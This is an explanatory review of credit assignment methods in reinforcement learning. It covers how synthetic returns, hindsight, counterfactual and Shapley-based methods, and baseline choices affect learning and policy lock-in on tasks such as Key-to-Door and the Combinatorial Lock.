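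### How standard learners fail

Most of the learners tested on Key-to-Door use policy gradients, which make the actions in an episode more or less likely according to the return that followed them. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, uses the raw return. Most later methods subtract a baseline, which estimates the return the agent could expect before it acted, so an action becomes more likely only if the return exceeds that estimate. The difference is called the advantage. In an actor-critic method, a second network, the critic, learns the baseline.

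In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) ran IMPALA, an actor-critic system, on a version with 15, 60 and 10 steps in the three rooms. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and the door gave 5. IMPALA learned to collect all the apples but never learned to pick up the key consistently. Hung and colleagues had reported the same pattern.

Adjusting the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because the two halves of the task need different settings. Heavy discounting helps the agent learn to collect apples, since each apple closely follows the moves that led to it. Zheng and colleagues used a factor of 0.92 inside the apple room when they set the weights by hand. Over the whole episode, that factor would shrink the door's reward of 10 to less than 0.006 when crediting moves in the first room. A factor close to 1 preserves the door's reward but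 also includes the noise from all the apples.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses two versions of the task to separate noise from the other difficulties. Both have ten apples and a door that pays 1. In the low-variance version, every apple pays 1. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode either all pay 1 or all pay 10, at random.

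In the high-variance version, an agent that collects every apple gets a total reward of 10 or 100 from them, so its baseline in the first room is 55. The table shows the advantage it calculates for its choice about the key.

| | Apples pay 10 each | Apples pay 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and opens the door | 46 | −44 |
| Leaves the key | 45 | −45 |

Taking the key adds 1 to the total reward in both columns, while good luck adds 90. If the agent takes the key in an unlucky episode, the update makes it less likely to take the key again. By the formula, it takes 16,200 episodes with the key and 16,200 without it before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error. In the low-variance version, one episode of each kind would be enough for an agent that never misses an apple.

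The results follow the same pattern. Actor-critic solved the low-variance version perfectly, but in the high-variance version it needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. Even if each episode lasted 300 steps, that would be ten million episodes, hundreds of times more than the formula requires. The formula assumes a comparison of two fixed options using all the data collected, whereas an actor-critic agent changes its policy after every batch of noisy episodes and discards the earlier ones.

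The rooms and the key are the same in both versions, so poor exploration can't be the main reason for the difference. But raising the apples' value to 10 in half the episodes also raises their average from 1 to 5.5, so the door makes up a smaller share of the total reward. A better-controlled comparison would keep the average fixed, as Zheng and colleagues' formula does.

### Giving apples no weight

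The most direct fix is to ignore the rewards from apples when judging the action of picking up the key. Zheng and colleagues give each pair of moments a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward at the later moment counts towards the action at the earlier one. The weight depends on both states and on the time between them. TD(λ) is the special case in which the weight depends only on the time.

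They show the benefit in a simple task with one choice, a chain of noisy rewards and a final reward that depends on the choice. With T steps and a variance of σ² for each noisy reward, the full return after the choice has a variance of (T − 1)σ². Giving the final reward a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 reduces the variance to zero, and the estimate is still correct on average.

When Zheng and colleagues set the weights for Key-to-Door by hand, the agent learned faster than with any other method they tried. But setting the weights by hand requires knowing that the key opens the door, so they also trained a network to find them. The policy first learns from a batch of episodes using the current weights. The method then measures the policy's ordinary returns on new episodes and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved those returns.

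The learned weights came to resemble the handmade ones, and in most configurations this agent was the next fastest to learn to open the door, ahead of ordinary actor-critic, Hung and colleagues' own method and a simplified form of RUDDER. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out parts of RUDDER may have hurt its performance. Ordinary returns still train the weights, so noise from the apples can slow that stage of learning instead. The version that weights rewards also needs complete episodes, so the researchers left it out of their tests on Atari games.

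### Synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues' method learns which earlier states help to predict a later reward. The agent stores a representation of every state it has visited in the episode. At each step t, it tries to predict the reward as:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

Here b(sₜ) is the part of the reward predicted from the current state. Each c is the contribution of one earlier state, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that lets those contributions in only where they help predict the reward. Three neural networks learn b, c and g together.

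The current state is enough to predict the reward in the apple room but not at the door, where the agent gets 5 in some episodes and nothing in others. The reward at the door depends on whether the agent picked up the key earlier, so c becomes large for the state in which it did. The agent then receives c(s) as an extra reward, which Raposo and colleagues call a synthetic return, whenever it enters state s. This reward arrives the moment the agent picks up the key, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can reinforce that action.

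With synthetic returns added, IMPALA learned to take the key and open the door while still collecting all the apples. The synthetic return rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero in the other two rooms.

Two variants with penalties show that the method doesn't depend on a positive reward at the end. In one, opening the door gave no reward, but the agent received a penalty of 1 for each step in the last room. Opening the door ended the episode, so the key was useful only for stopping the penalties sooner. The agent still learned to fetch it, and the synthetic return for the key was still positive. This works because b accounts for the penalty the agent can expect in the last room, and c measures how much better the agent does with the key. In the other variant, the first room held two keys. The penalty for opening the door was 1 with the yellow key and 2 with the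 red one, and the penalty for failing to open it was 5. The agent learned to take the yellow key.

The most striking result at the time was on the Atari game *Skiing*, which gives the penalties for all missed gates together at the end. IMPALA with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while Agent57, the earlier record holder, had needed 43.5 billion. But these were the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between runs and sensitivity to the settings.

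The method learns associations, so it can credit the wrong state. If the agent always passes a particular cell after picking up the key, that cell predicts the door's reward as well as the key does, and the equation doesn't determine how to split the credit between them. The method also has a problem when the agent can see at the door that it has the key, as in Zheng and colleagues' version, because b can then predict the reward from the current state and leave nothing for c to explain. RUDDER has the same problem with late inputs that summarise earlier events. Raposo and colleagues also expect the method to do worse when earlier states affect many later rewards, because the gate relies on them affecting few.

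### Inferring the action from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, had taken a different approach, based on what an outcome reveals about the action that came before it. The method learns a hindsight distribution, the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that a particular outcome followed. It then divides this by the probability that the policy gave to the action in the first place. By Bayes' rule:

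P(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

The right-hand side shows how much more likely the action made the outcome. Suppose an agent takes the key in 20% of episodes and always opens the door with it. If the door opened, the agent must have taken the key, so the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. If an apple gave a reward, the chance that the agent took the key is still 20%, so the ratio is 1 for both actions. The learner multiplies each reward by these ratios, so the door's reward favours taking the key and the apples' rewards favour neither action.

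Pignatelli and colleagues class this as a method that conditions on the future, because it waits until the episode ends and uses later events to judge earlier ones. It also gives an estimate for every available action, whereas ordinary policy gradients learn directly only about the action the agent chose.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested these two advantages separately. In *Shortcut*, the agent can take a long path or an action that goes straight to the end. When it takes the long path, the hindsight distribution shows that the shortcut could have led to the same final state, so the learner can credit the shortcut without having used it. Hindsight credit assignment moved the policy towards the shortcut faster than the standard method did, and its advantage was larger when the policy usually took the long path.

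In *Delayed Effect*, the first action determines whether the episode ends with a reward or a penalty of 1. The states in between give random rewards with a standard deviation of σ, which can hide the first action's effect. With an effect of 2 and two noisy states, the formula gives 4σ² episodes of each kind, so even σ = 5 requires 100. Learning from full returns can still work when the middle states don't show the agent everything it needs, but those returns include all of this noise.

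The hindsight distribution is hard to learn because it depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment. In the example above, a door that stays shut means the agent left the key, whatever the policy. But after an apple, the correct probability that the agent took the key is always the policy's probability of taking it. If the agent starts taking the key in 40% of episodes and the model still gives 20%, the ratio for taking the key falls to 0.5 after every apple, and the learner wrongly treats apples as evidence against taking the key.

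*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found this lag in harder versions of *Shortcut* and *Delayed Effect* with more states and actions. The method significantly outperformed the standard one on every task when given a perfect hindsight distribution, but a learned distribution had trouble keeping up with the changing policy. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make the estimate worse. Starting the estimate from the current policy and learning only a correction helped, and this avoids the mistake with the apples as long as the correction stays small.

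Velu and colleagues (2023) worked on a more stable way to estimate the ratio in *Hindsight-DICE*. They also point out that at the start of training, the agent's actions may carry so little information about the return that there is hardly anything to learn from.

### Separating luck from skill

Mesnard and colleagues use the later part of an episode to estimate how lucky the agent was, and then subtract the luck. They give the example of a beginner who plays badly in a football match but wins because of a strong teammate. A policy gradient would reinforce all the beginner's mistakes. The beginner couldn't have known about the teammate before the match, but the estimate of luck can fairly include the teammate's skill afterwards, because the beginner's actions didn't affect it.

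In the high-variance Key-to-Door task, the value of an apple varies by chance between episodes. An agent that knows this value after the episode can use a baseline of 100 in lucky episodes and 10 in unlucky ones. The advantage of taking the key is then 1 in both, and the advantage of leaving it is 0. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if such information is independent of the action being judged, adding it to the baseline keeps the policy gradient correct on average and never increases the variance of the advantage.

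Counterfactual credit assignment learns what to put in the baseline. One network takes the whole episode as input and produces a summary for each step. Training adjusts the summary to predict the return as well as possible. A classifier then uses the summary to predict which action the agent took. If its predictions are better than the policy's probabilities, training changes the summary to remove the extra information about the action.

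This method learned to open the door quickly and consistently in the high-variance version and matched actor-critic in the low-variance one. Two forms of hindsight credit assignment did worse in both. They did poorly even in the low-variance version, where there was little noise to remove, and Mesnard and colleagues suggest that inaccurate hindsight models were the cause.

They also tested counterfactual credit assignment on episodes that mix up to six unrelated tasks, with the reward for each choice arriving several rooms later. The rewards for the six tasks were 80, 4, 100, 6, 2 and 10. Actor-critic learned only the tasks with rewards of 80 and 100, even after two billion steps, because the variation in those rewards hid the smaller ones. Counterfactual credit assignment learned all six tasks in fewer than 500 million steps.

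The method fails when the summary contains information about the action. If the summary revealed whether the agent took the key, the baseline in a lucky episode would be 101 with the key and 100 without it. The advantage would be zero either way, so the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which the agent treats every result as luck.

A mild form of this problem appeared in a one-step task. The agent had to match its action to a number it saw, and received a noisy reward and some feedback about what had happened. At very low noise, counterfactual credit assignment did worse than an ordinary policy gradient, because a small leak led it to attribute some deserved reward to chance. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance fall dramatically.

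### Crediting actions for rewards instead of states

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, traced much of the trouble with hindsight credit assignment to its choice of outcome, which in the original method's main form is the later state. In Key-to-Door, every state after the first room records whether the agent has the key. When the agent reaches an apple with the key in hand, the learner can infer with certainty that the agent took the key, so it credits taking the key for the apple's reward.

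For an agent that takes the key half the time, the ratio at every apple is then 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it in episodes where the agent took it, and the reverse in episodes where it didn't. These errors cancel on average, but in any one episode the learner credits its choice with all the reward from the apples, as REINFORCE does. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that state-based hindsight gives exactly the same update as REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Detailed observations, such as camera images, come close to this condition because almost every action leaves some visible trace.

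Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), uses the reward as the outcome. It multiplies each later reward by a contribution coefficient:

w(s, a, r) = P(a | s, r) / π(a | s) − 1

The coefficient is positive if the action makes a reward of size r more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the action makes no difference. An apple gives the same reward with or without the key, so its coefficient is zero and it adds no noise.

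The researchers tested COCOA on a one-dimensional Key-to-Door track with a distance of 100 between the key and the door. They first calculated the exact coefficients and values, to separate the quality of each method from that of its learned model. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a policy gradient with perfect action values. State-based hindsight with exact probabilities was barely better than REINFORCE, so its weakness here doesn't come from a poorly trained network. COCOA also learned faster than all the alternatives when neural networks learned the coefficients. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew, while the other methods got worse.

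COCOA works less well when a distractor gives the same reward as the outcome that matters, as in the middle version of Zheng and colleagues' task, where a good apple and the door each give a reward of 10. If an agent takes the key half the time, always uses it and collects every apple, it receives an average of 6.25 rewards of 10 in an episode with the key and 5.25 in one without. The coefficient for taking the key is therefore 6.25/5.75 − 1, or about 0.09. It would be 1 if the door gave a distinct reward. COCOA therefore spreads the credit for the door over every reward of 10, including the apples.

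With exact coefficients, this would still remove most of the noise. The estimated advantage of the key would average 5, the correct value, with a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 33. But a network has to learn the difference between 0.09 and zero from noisy data. Meulemans and colleagues found that COCOA did noticeably worse when they gave the treasure behind the door the same value as one of the distractors. A second version, which identifies outcomes by learned features of the rewarding object instead of by the reward's size, performed well. The false credit also returns if every state gives a slightly different reward, because the reward then identifies the state.

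### When the immediate reward is noisy

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a source of noise that COCOA leaves in place. COCOA applies its coefficients only to rewards that arrive after the current step. It handles the immediate reward as REINFORCE does, by making the action more likely in proportion to that reward. If the immediate reward is random, the update is random too, even with a perfect hindsight model.

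In a 50-step version of the umbrella problem, only the agent's first action matters. The last step pays +0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. Every earlier step pays −0.08 or +0.12 at random. Over a whole episode, the total of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the first action changes the return by only 0.04. A learner that compares full returns would need about 2,450 episodes with each first action, or roughly 245,000 steps in total, to detect this difference. COCOA removes the later noise when it evaluates the first action, but each random reward still pushes the policy towards or away from the action that came with it. Together, these pushes outweigh the signal from the last step.

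The remedy, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), changes the formula slightly by applying the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well. A random reward gives no evidence about which action was taken, so the ratio is 1 for every action and the update is zero. When both methods used exact hindsight probabilities, R-HCA learned the umbrella task much faster than COCOA. In a simpler test with two actions, whose rewards averaged −0.5 and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 5, the variance of the update fell from 5.99 to 0.11.

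Key-to-Door had largely hidden this flaw. The step where the agent picks up the key has no noisy reward, so COCOA's handling of immediate rewards does less harm there. The track isolated long-term credit assignment, as Meulemans and colleagues had designed it to, but success on it didn't show that COCOA could handle noise everywhere.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA's updates never have higher variance than COCOA's in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end. In other environments, COCOA's variance can occasionally be lower, because noise in its immediate term may happen to offset variation in later rewards.

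The advantage remained when both methods had to learn their hindsight models. R-HCA was fastest on the umbrella task, followed by COCOA, and both beat actor-critic with three values of λ. State-based hindsight did no better than actor-critic, as expected from Meulemans and colleagues' analysis.

A second task, *Planned Catch*, varies delay and noise separately, so it better shows when these methods are worth using. A fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, so the agent may have to choose where to leave it long before the fruit lands. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Every earlier step gives a reward of +κ or −κ at random.

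At κ = 1.5, R-HCA did well however early the paddle froze. Actor-critic failed almost completely when the paddle froze after 4 steps but became competitive when it never froze early, because the last useful moves then came just before the outcome. At κ = 0.5, actor-critic was the best method at nearly every setting. The noise formula helps explain this. When the first move decides between a catch and a miss, the formula gives 171 episodes of each kind at κ = 1.5 but only 19 at κ = 0.5. A learned hindsight model therefore has little noise to remove at κ = 0.5, and it adds errors of its own.

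Hindsight had no advantage on two standard control tasks with frequent, informative rewards. Actor-critic learned slightly faster than R-HCA on *CartPole*, where the agent balances a pole. It did much better than R-HCA on *Lunar Lander*, where the reward at each step combines speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that such a mixed reward makes it hard for the model to infer which action was responsible, and that the resulting ratios mislead the policy.

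They suggest combining the two approaches, using hindsight only at the steps where it is likely to help and ordinary temporal-difference learning everywhere else. This would require a way to identify those steps during training. It would also still require a hindsight model that keeps up with the policy, the difficulty that Schubert found in 2022 and that Ramesh and colleagues still list as a key challenge.

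## How a nearer reward fixes the policy before credit arrives

With all of these methods, the agent has to reach the goal to learn from it, and its policy determines how often it does. On the fork, going left reaches the bait in two moves, so the estimate for going left rises first and the agent goes left more often. It then reaches the goal less often and has fewer chances to correct its low estimate for going right. This becomes lock-in once the policy is nearly deterministic on the worse choice, because the agent then almost never samples the better one.

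### The loop on the fork

With the one-step rule and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for turning right needs 100 trips to the goal to overtake the estimate for turning left. Suppose the agent chooses by comparing the two estimates, and its odds of going left rather than right are:

e^(10 × [Q(fork, left) − Q(fork, right)]) to 1

Both estimates start at zero, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right at first. After it has gone left 10 times, it goes right about 21% of the time, and after 20 times, about 5%. By the time the estimate for left is close to 0.495, the agent has reached the goal only about eight times and goes right once in 142 episodes. It needs roughly 7,500 episodes in total to complete its 100 trips to the goal, while an agent that alternated between the corridors would need 200. If the 10 in the exponent were 20, the agent would go right only once in about 20,000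 episodes at its worst point.

Much of this happens because the reward is passed back slowly. If the same agent used Monte Carlo estimates, it would recover in about 250 episodes, even if it had completely learned the left corridor before its first trip right. Either way, the agent escapes because it never completely stops trying the right corridor. Some policy-gradient methods lack this protection and can get stuck permanently, even when there is no delay.

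### Why a low baseline strengthens whatever the agent just did

After action a earns a return of r(a), the basic policy-gradient update is:

θ ← θ + α[r(a) − b] ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and b is the baseline. The last factor is the direction that raises the probability of action a, so a return below the baseline lowers it.

Changing the baseline can greatly change the update from a single episode, though it doesn't change the average update. Suppose an agent at the fork goes left or right with equal probability, and θ is its preference for right over left. The table shows how θ changes after one episode with a step size of 1.

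| Baseline | After going left | After going right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | +0.96 | +0.10 |
| 0 | −0.25 | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With a baseline of −1 or 0, a trip left makes the agent more likely to go left again, because the trip earned a reward and the update doesn't account for the larger one in the other corridor. A run of trips left can therefore be self-reinforcing. With a baseline of 0.7, which lies between the two returns, a trip down either corridor moves the policy towards the goal.

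*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the effect of a low baseline committal behaviour, because the policy quickly commits to the actions it has already taken. A high baseline produces non-committal behaviour, in which the agent moves away from what it just did and keeps trying other actions. Researchers had mostly chosen baselines to reduce the variance of the updates, and Chung and colleagues set out to show that variance does not capture this difference.

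### Two arms and a permanent mistake

The simplest test is a bandit with two arms, where the better arm always gives a reward of 1 and the worse arm always gives 0. The reward is immediate and each episode contains a single choice, so credit assignment is trivial.

They used natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the probability of the action taken:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α[r(a) − b] / π(a)

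A rare action therefore has a large effect when it occurs. This method converges much faster than the basic one when gradients are exact. But with a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so choosing the worse arm makes the policy more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues ran the method 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. As the step size grew, the share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% and then 22%. Larger steps also made the policy deterministic sooner.

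Some of these runs never recover because the update rule makes the better arm less likely each time the agent chooses the worse one. With even odds at the start and a step size of 0.5, the chance of choosing the better arm falls from 50% to 27% after one choice of the worse arm, to 16% after two, and to 9% after three. The chance shrinks so fast that the agent has about a 24% probability of never choosing the better arm, however long it runs. That probability is 0.2% with a step size of 0.1 and 41% with a step size of 1.

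In this bandit, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, because choosing either arm then moves the policy towards the better one. The minimum-variance baseline also works. It equals 1 − p, where p is the probability of choosing the better arm, and it makes the update exactly +α whichever arm the agent chooses.

To separate the effect of commitment from that of variance, Chung and colleagues shifted this baseline up or down by the same amount, ε. Both shifts give the same variance but different guarantees. If the baseline is lowered by more than 1, the policy can converge to the worse arm. If it is shifted by less than 1 in either direction, the policy converges to the better arm. If it is raised by 1 or more, the preference for the better arm eventually exceeds any given level, but it may not stay above it.

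### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

With three arms, the policy can also settle on a worse arm under the minimum-variance baseline. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with a poor policy that chose these arms with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. When they lowered the baseline by 0.5, the policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on that same arm. When they raised it by 0.5, all 15 runs found the best arm, though sometimes more slowly.

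They proved that, for a bandit with these rewards, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a worse arm at any step size, so the problem isn't just slow learning. With a higher-variance baseline set between the two highest rewards, here between 0.7 and 1, the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1, because pulling any arm makes the best one more likely. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the best arm is worth, which the agent is still trying to learn.

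For natural policy gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards that gives rare actions the most weight. Suppose the policy has reached probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% for the three arms. The third arm is as rare as the first, so its reward of 0 lowers the average to about 0.51. The second arm's reward of 0.7 is well above that, so each pull of that arm raises its preference by 0.22α. With the policy's expected reward of 0.68 as the baseline, the same pull would raise the preference by only 0.02α.

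Most practitioners aim to use the expected reward, called the state value, as the baseline. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, runs with this baseline reached the best arm even from the bad start, but so slowly that the researchers doubled the length of training in a larger set of runs. When all arms started with equal probability, the state value and the minimum-variance baseline both worked very well, but some runs with the lowered baseline still failed.

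These tests use the true state value. With a delayed reward, the agent has to learn that value, and a poor estimate can make the problem worse. Suppose an actor-critic agent on the fork uses one-step estimates and has gone left 20 times. Its critic values the fork at 0.30 but still values the first cell of the right-hand corridor at about 0. When the agent turns right, the one-step error is 0.99 × 0 − 0.30 = −0.30, so the update makes turning right less likely, even if the agent reaches the goal nine moves later. Going left brings no such penalty, so the wrong credit directly pushes the policy towards lock-in.

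### Near and far goals on a grid

Chung and colleagues proved their results only for bandits, so they ran experiments in larger environments. One is a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three goals are worth about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.87 from the start, so the furthest goal is the best choice.

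Each update used the exact action values of the current policy, so errors in estimating credit can't explain the results. With natural policy gradient and a lowered baseline, the policy lost its randomness faster and earned less. When the baseline was lowered by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that didn't reach any goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines generally earned more but stayed too random to be fully optimal.

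Exact action values don't prevent lock-in, because a step towards the furthest room is worth little if the agent usually turns back. Once the agent stops going there, it has little chance to improve its behaviour in that room.

A smaller, 5 by 5 grid resembles the fork more closely, with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1. Chung and colleagues ran the basic policy gradient on it with several fixed baselines. Runs with negative baselines converged faster, but some settled on a worse policy. Runs with higher baselines were more likely to reach the best policy. They add that raising the baseline too far eventually hurts performance by increasing variance.

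The pattern was less clear when they used the basic policy gradient in the four rooms. Raising and lowering the minimum-variance baseline by the same fixed amount made little difference. When they scaled the shift to the size of the agent's advantages, the higher baseline kept the policy more random, but the agent also earned less reward. They say the difference between natural and basic policy gradient isn't fully understood. The experiments are good evidence that a low baseline makes the agent commit faster, but weaker evidence that a high one improves the final policy.

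With REINFORCE and a constant baseline of 1, agents in the four rooms first learned to reach the goal worth 0.6 and then moved on to the one worth 1. An agent that prefers the smaller reward partway through training may therefore still learn the best policy. To tell whether the agent is locked in, an experimenter also has to check whether it still tries for the larger one.

### How fast is too fast?

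*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy commits to an action if the agent happens to take it at every step. As that action's probability grows, the total probability of all the other actions shrinks. The committal rate is the largest power k for which this total shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, where t is the number of steps.

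The critical value is 1. Suppose the leftover probability is 1/t at each step from the second onwards. The chance of taking the same action every time up to step T is:

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)…(1 − 1/T) = 1/T

This product falls to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the leftover probability is 1/t² instead, the product never falls below one half, so the agent has at least an even chance of repeating the action forever.

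Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The basic policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. When all rewards are positive, natural policy gradient without a baseline can fail permanently because the probability left for other actions shrinks exponentially, which makes its rate infinite.

A low committal rate isn't enough. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of zero, because every action becomes less likely after the agent takes it. For the same reason, the policy never converges.

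An algorithm that commits to good and bad actions at the same rate can't both be guaranteed to find the best policy and close the gap to it faster than in proportion to 1/t. This theorem assumes that the algorithm learns only from its own current policy and that repeating the best action never does worse than mixing in others. An algorithm given the best reward in advance could avoid the trade-off by committing quickly to the best action alone.

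Practical methods such as PPO build on natural policy gradient, so Mei and colleagues use this result to explain why these methods can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because PPO also limits the size of each update, and Mei and colleagues do not establish what effect such limits have.

Given this trade-off, a simple remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If 22% of runs fail, as in the worst case on the two-armed bandit, five independent runs would all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. But this helps little on a task where nearly every run locks in.

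### When convergence is certain

Researchers have proved that several methods guarantee a policy reaches the best action. Chung and colleagues choose actions with a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and correct the updates for the difference between the two policies. Natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest probability of trying an arm falls more slowly than 1/√t. An agent that picks a direction at random in one episode out of ten meets this condition. The correction can increase variance when the policy is close to random, but it reduces variance when the policy is nearly deterministic, which is when lock-in happens.

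Another common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random. Chung and colleagues point out that this may keep the agent from converging to a worse policy, but it also stops the agent from settling completely on the best one.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with the state value as its baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, without a separate policy, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't explain this convergence. When one action dominates the policy, the state value is close to that action's own reward, so the advantage of repeating it is nearly zero and the action's committal rate falls from infinity to 1. If the agent then samples a better action, the state value rises above the dominant action's reward,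 and repeating the dominant action then makes it less likely.

The proof requires the true state value and, when rewards are noisy, a carefully shrinking step size. The version for problems with many states assumes exact action values and a chance of starting in every state. Most mazes have a fixed starting cell, and an agent learning from delayed rewards initially has neither the true state value nor exact action values.

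Earlier proofs that the basic policy gradient converges required small step sizes, but *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that on bandits with noisy rewards, it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size. The key step is proving that the agent never repeats a single action forever. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result, under additional assumptions, to bandit policies that represent actions by shared features.

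These guarantees describe eventual behavior, which can take a very long time to appear. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* includes a simulation with 20 actions, in which the best had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95. The rewards were very noisy, and the policy started with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best action. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million steps before it moved to the best action. An experimenter who stopped after one million steps could not have told this delay from a permanent failure.

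### A chain with an exit at every step

The Combinatorial Lock combines a delayed reward with smaller, immediate ones. Li, Lee and Bareinboim built it in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) as a chain of T steps with two actions at each position. The correct action moves the agent one step forward and gives no reward except on the last step, where it gives 1. The other action is a shortcut that ends the episode at once and gives γ^(T−p)/2 at position p, counting from zero.

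The shortcut's reward grows slightly along the chain, just enough to cancel the discounting, so every early exit has the same discounted return, γ^T/2, measured from the start of the chain. Completing the chain has a discounted return of γ^(T−1). With T = 15 and γ = 0.99, these values are 0.43 and 0.87, so leaving early gives up about half the return.

An agent that chooses at random completes this chain once in 32,768 episodes. Going on is never the worse choice here, unlike in the version of the fork with nine chances to fail, because the agent can always leave later for the same discounted reward. But if the agent acts at random after the first step, going on at the first step is worth only 0.00003 more than leaving, a difference that ordinary estimation error can hide. For a one-step learner, the error also tends to favour leaving, because the exit's reward arrives immediately while the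 value of going on has to propagate back from later steps.

To reduce the role of exploration, Li and colleagues stored one complete, optimal run through the chain in every method's replay buffer. In principle, that run contains enough information to solve the task. At a chain length of 15, after seven replays of the run with a learning rate of 0.1, a Monte Carlo learner's estimated value of continuing from the start would exceed the value of leaving. The experiment tests whether a method learns from the run before its policy settles on the shortcuts.

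Li and colleagues compared their method with PPO, REINFORCE, RUDDER, synthetic returns, COCOA, counterfactual credit assignment and two forms of hindsight credit assignment, among others. They tested chains of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps, with 20 runs at each length and up to 10,000 episodes per run. A run succeeded if the probability of the correct action stayed above 0.9 at every position for 200 episodes in a row. Only the full version of the new method kept working beyond length 10, and the success rates of all the competing methods had collapsed by length 15.

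Li and colleagues had predicted this collapse because they expected the shortcuts to fix the policy before credit reached the start of the chain. The results fit that explanation, but success rates alone can't confirm it, because the policy in a failed run might have become fixed early or might still have been changing when the episodes ran out.

### Replaying an episode with different actions

Their method, φ-PPO, gives credit by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It works in four steps:

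1. The agent plays an episode, or takes one from its replay buffer.
2. The method picks a random set of steps and simulates the episode again, with new actions drawn from the current policy at those steps. It keeps the recorded outcomes wherever the state and action match the original episode.
3. The original return minus the simulated return measures what the replaced actions contributed together.
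4. A Shapley formula divides these joint contributions among the individual actions.

Suppose the agent turns right at the fork in 20% of episodes, including this one. Resampling its choice there would send it left 80% of the time, for a return of 0.495 instead of 0.914. The right turn therefore gets an average credit of 0.8 × 0.419, or about 0.33. Resampling the moves in the corridor doesn't change the return, so they get zero credit.

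On the Combinatorial Lock, every correct action matters equally, because exiting at any step ends the run with the same discounted reward. If the current policy is random and T = 15, each action in the supplied run has a true credit of about 0.029. On the first replay, the first action gets as much credit as the last, whereas the one-step rule would update only the last. Li and colleagues proved that these credits leave the average policy gradient unchanged, so they don't change which policy is best.

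The new credits alone weren't enough, because failed episodes diluted the one good example. The full method therefore adds prioritised trajectory replay, which stores whole episodes, replays the parts with large credits more often and recalculates the credits for the current policy. PPO with prioritised replay but without the new credits also failed. The combination learned in a roughly constant number of episodes, even as the chain grew.

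The method's success rate still declined on the longest chains. If the policy is random and the method redraws 12 actions, a simulated run has a 1 in 4,096 chance of surviving all 12. Most simulations therefore fail to complete the chain, which makes the credit estimates noisy. Li and colleagues used 16 simulations per episode.

Those simulations also add many environment steps. Li and colleagues report that each episode takes 17 times as many steps as an episode for a competing method. The new method needed fewer episodes on the Lock, but it didn't use less simulation in total. It also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which many real tasks don't have. And because many simulations start partway along the successful route, the method gets experience there that the other methods don't. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better credit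 assignment and how much from better data.

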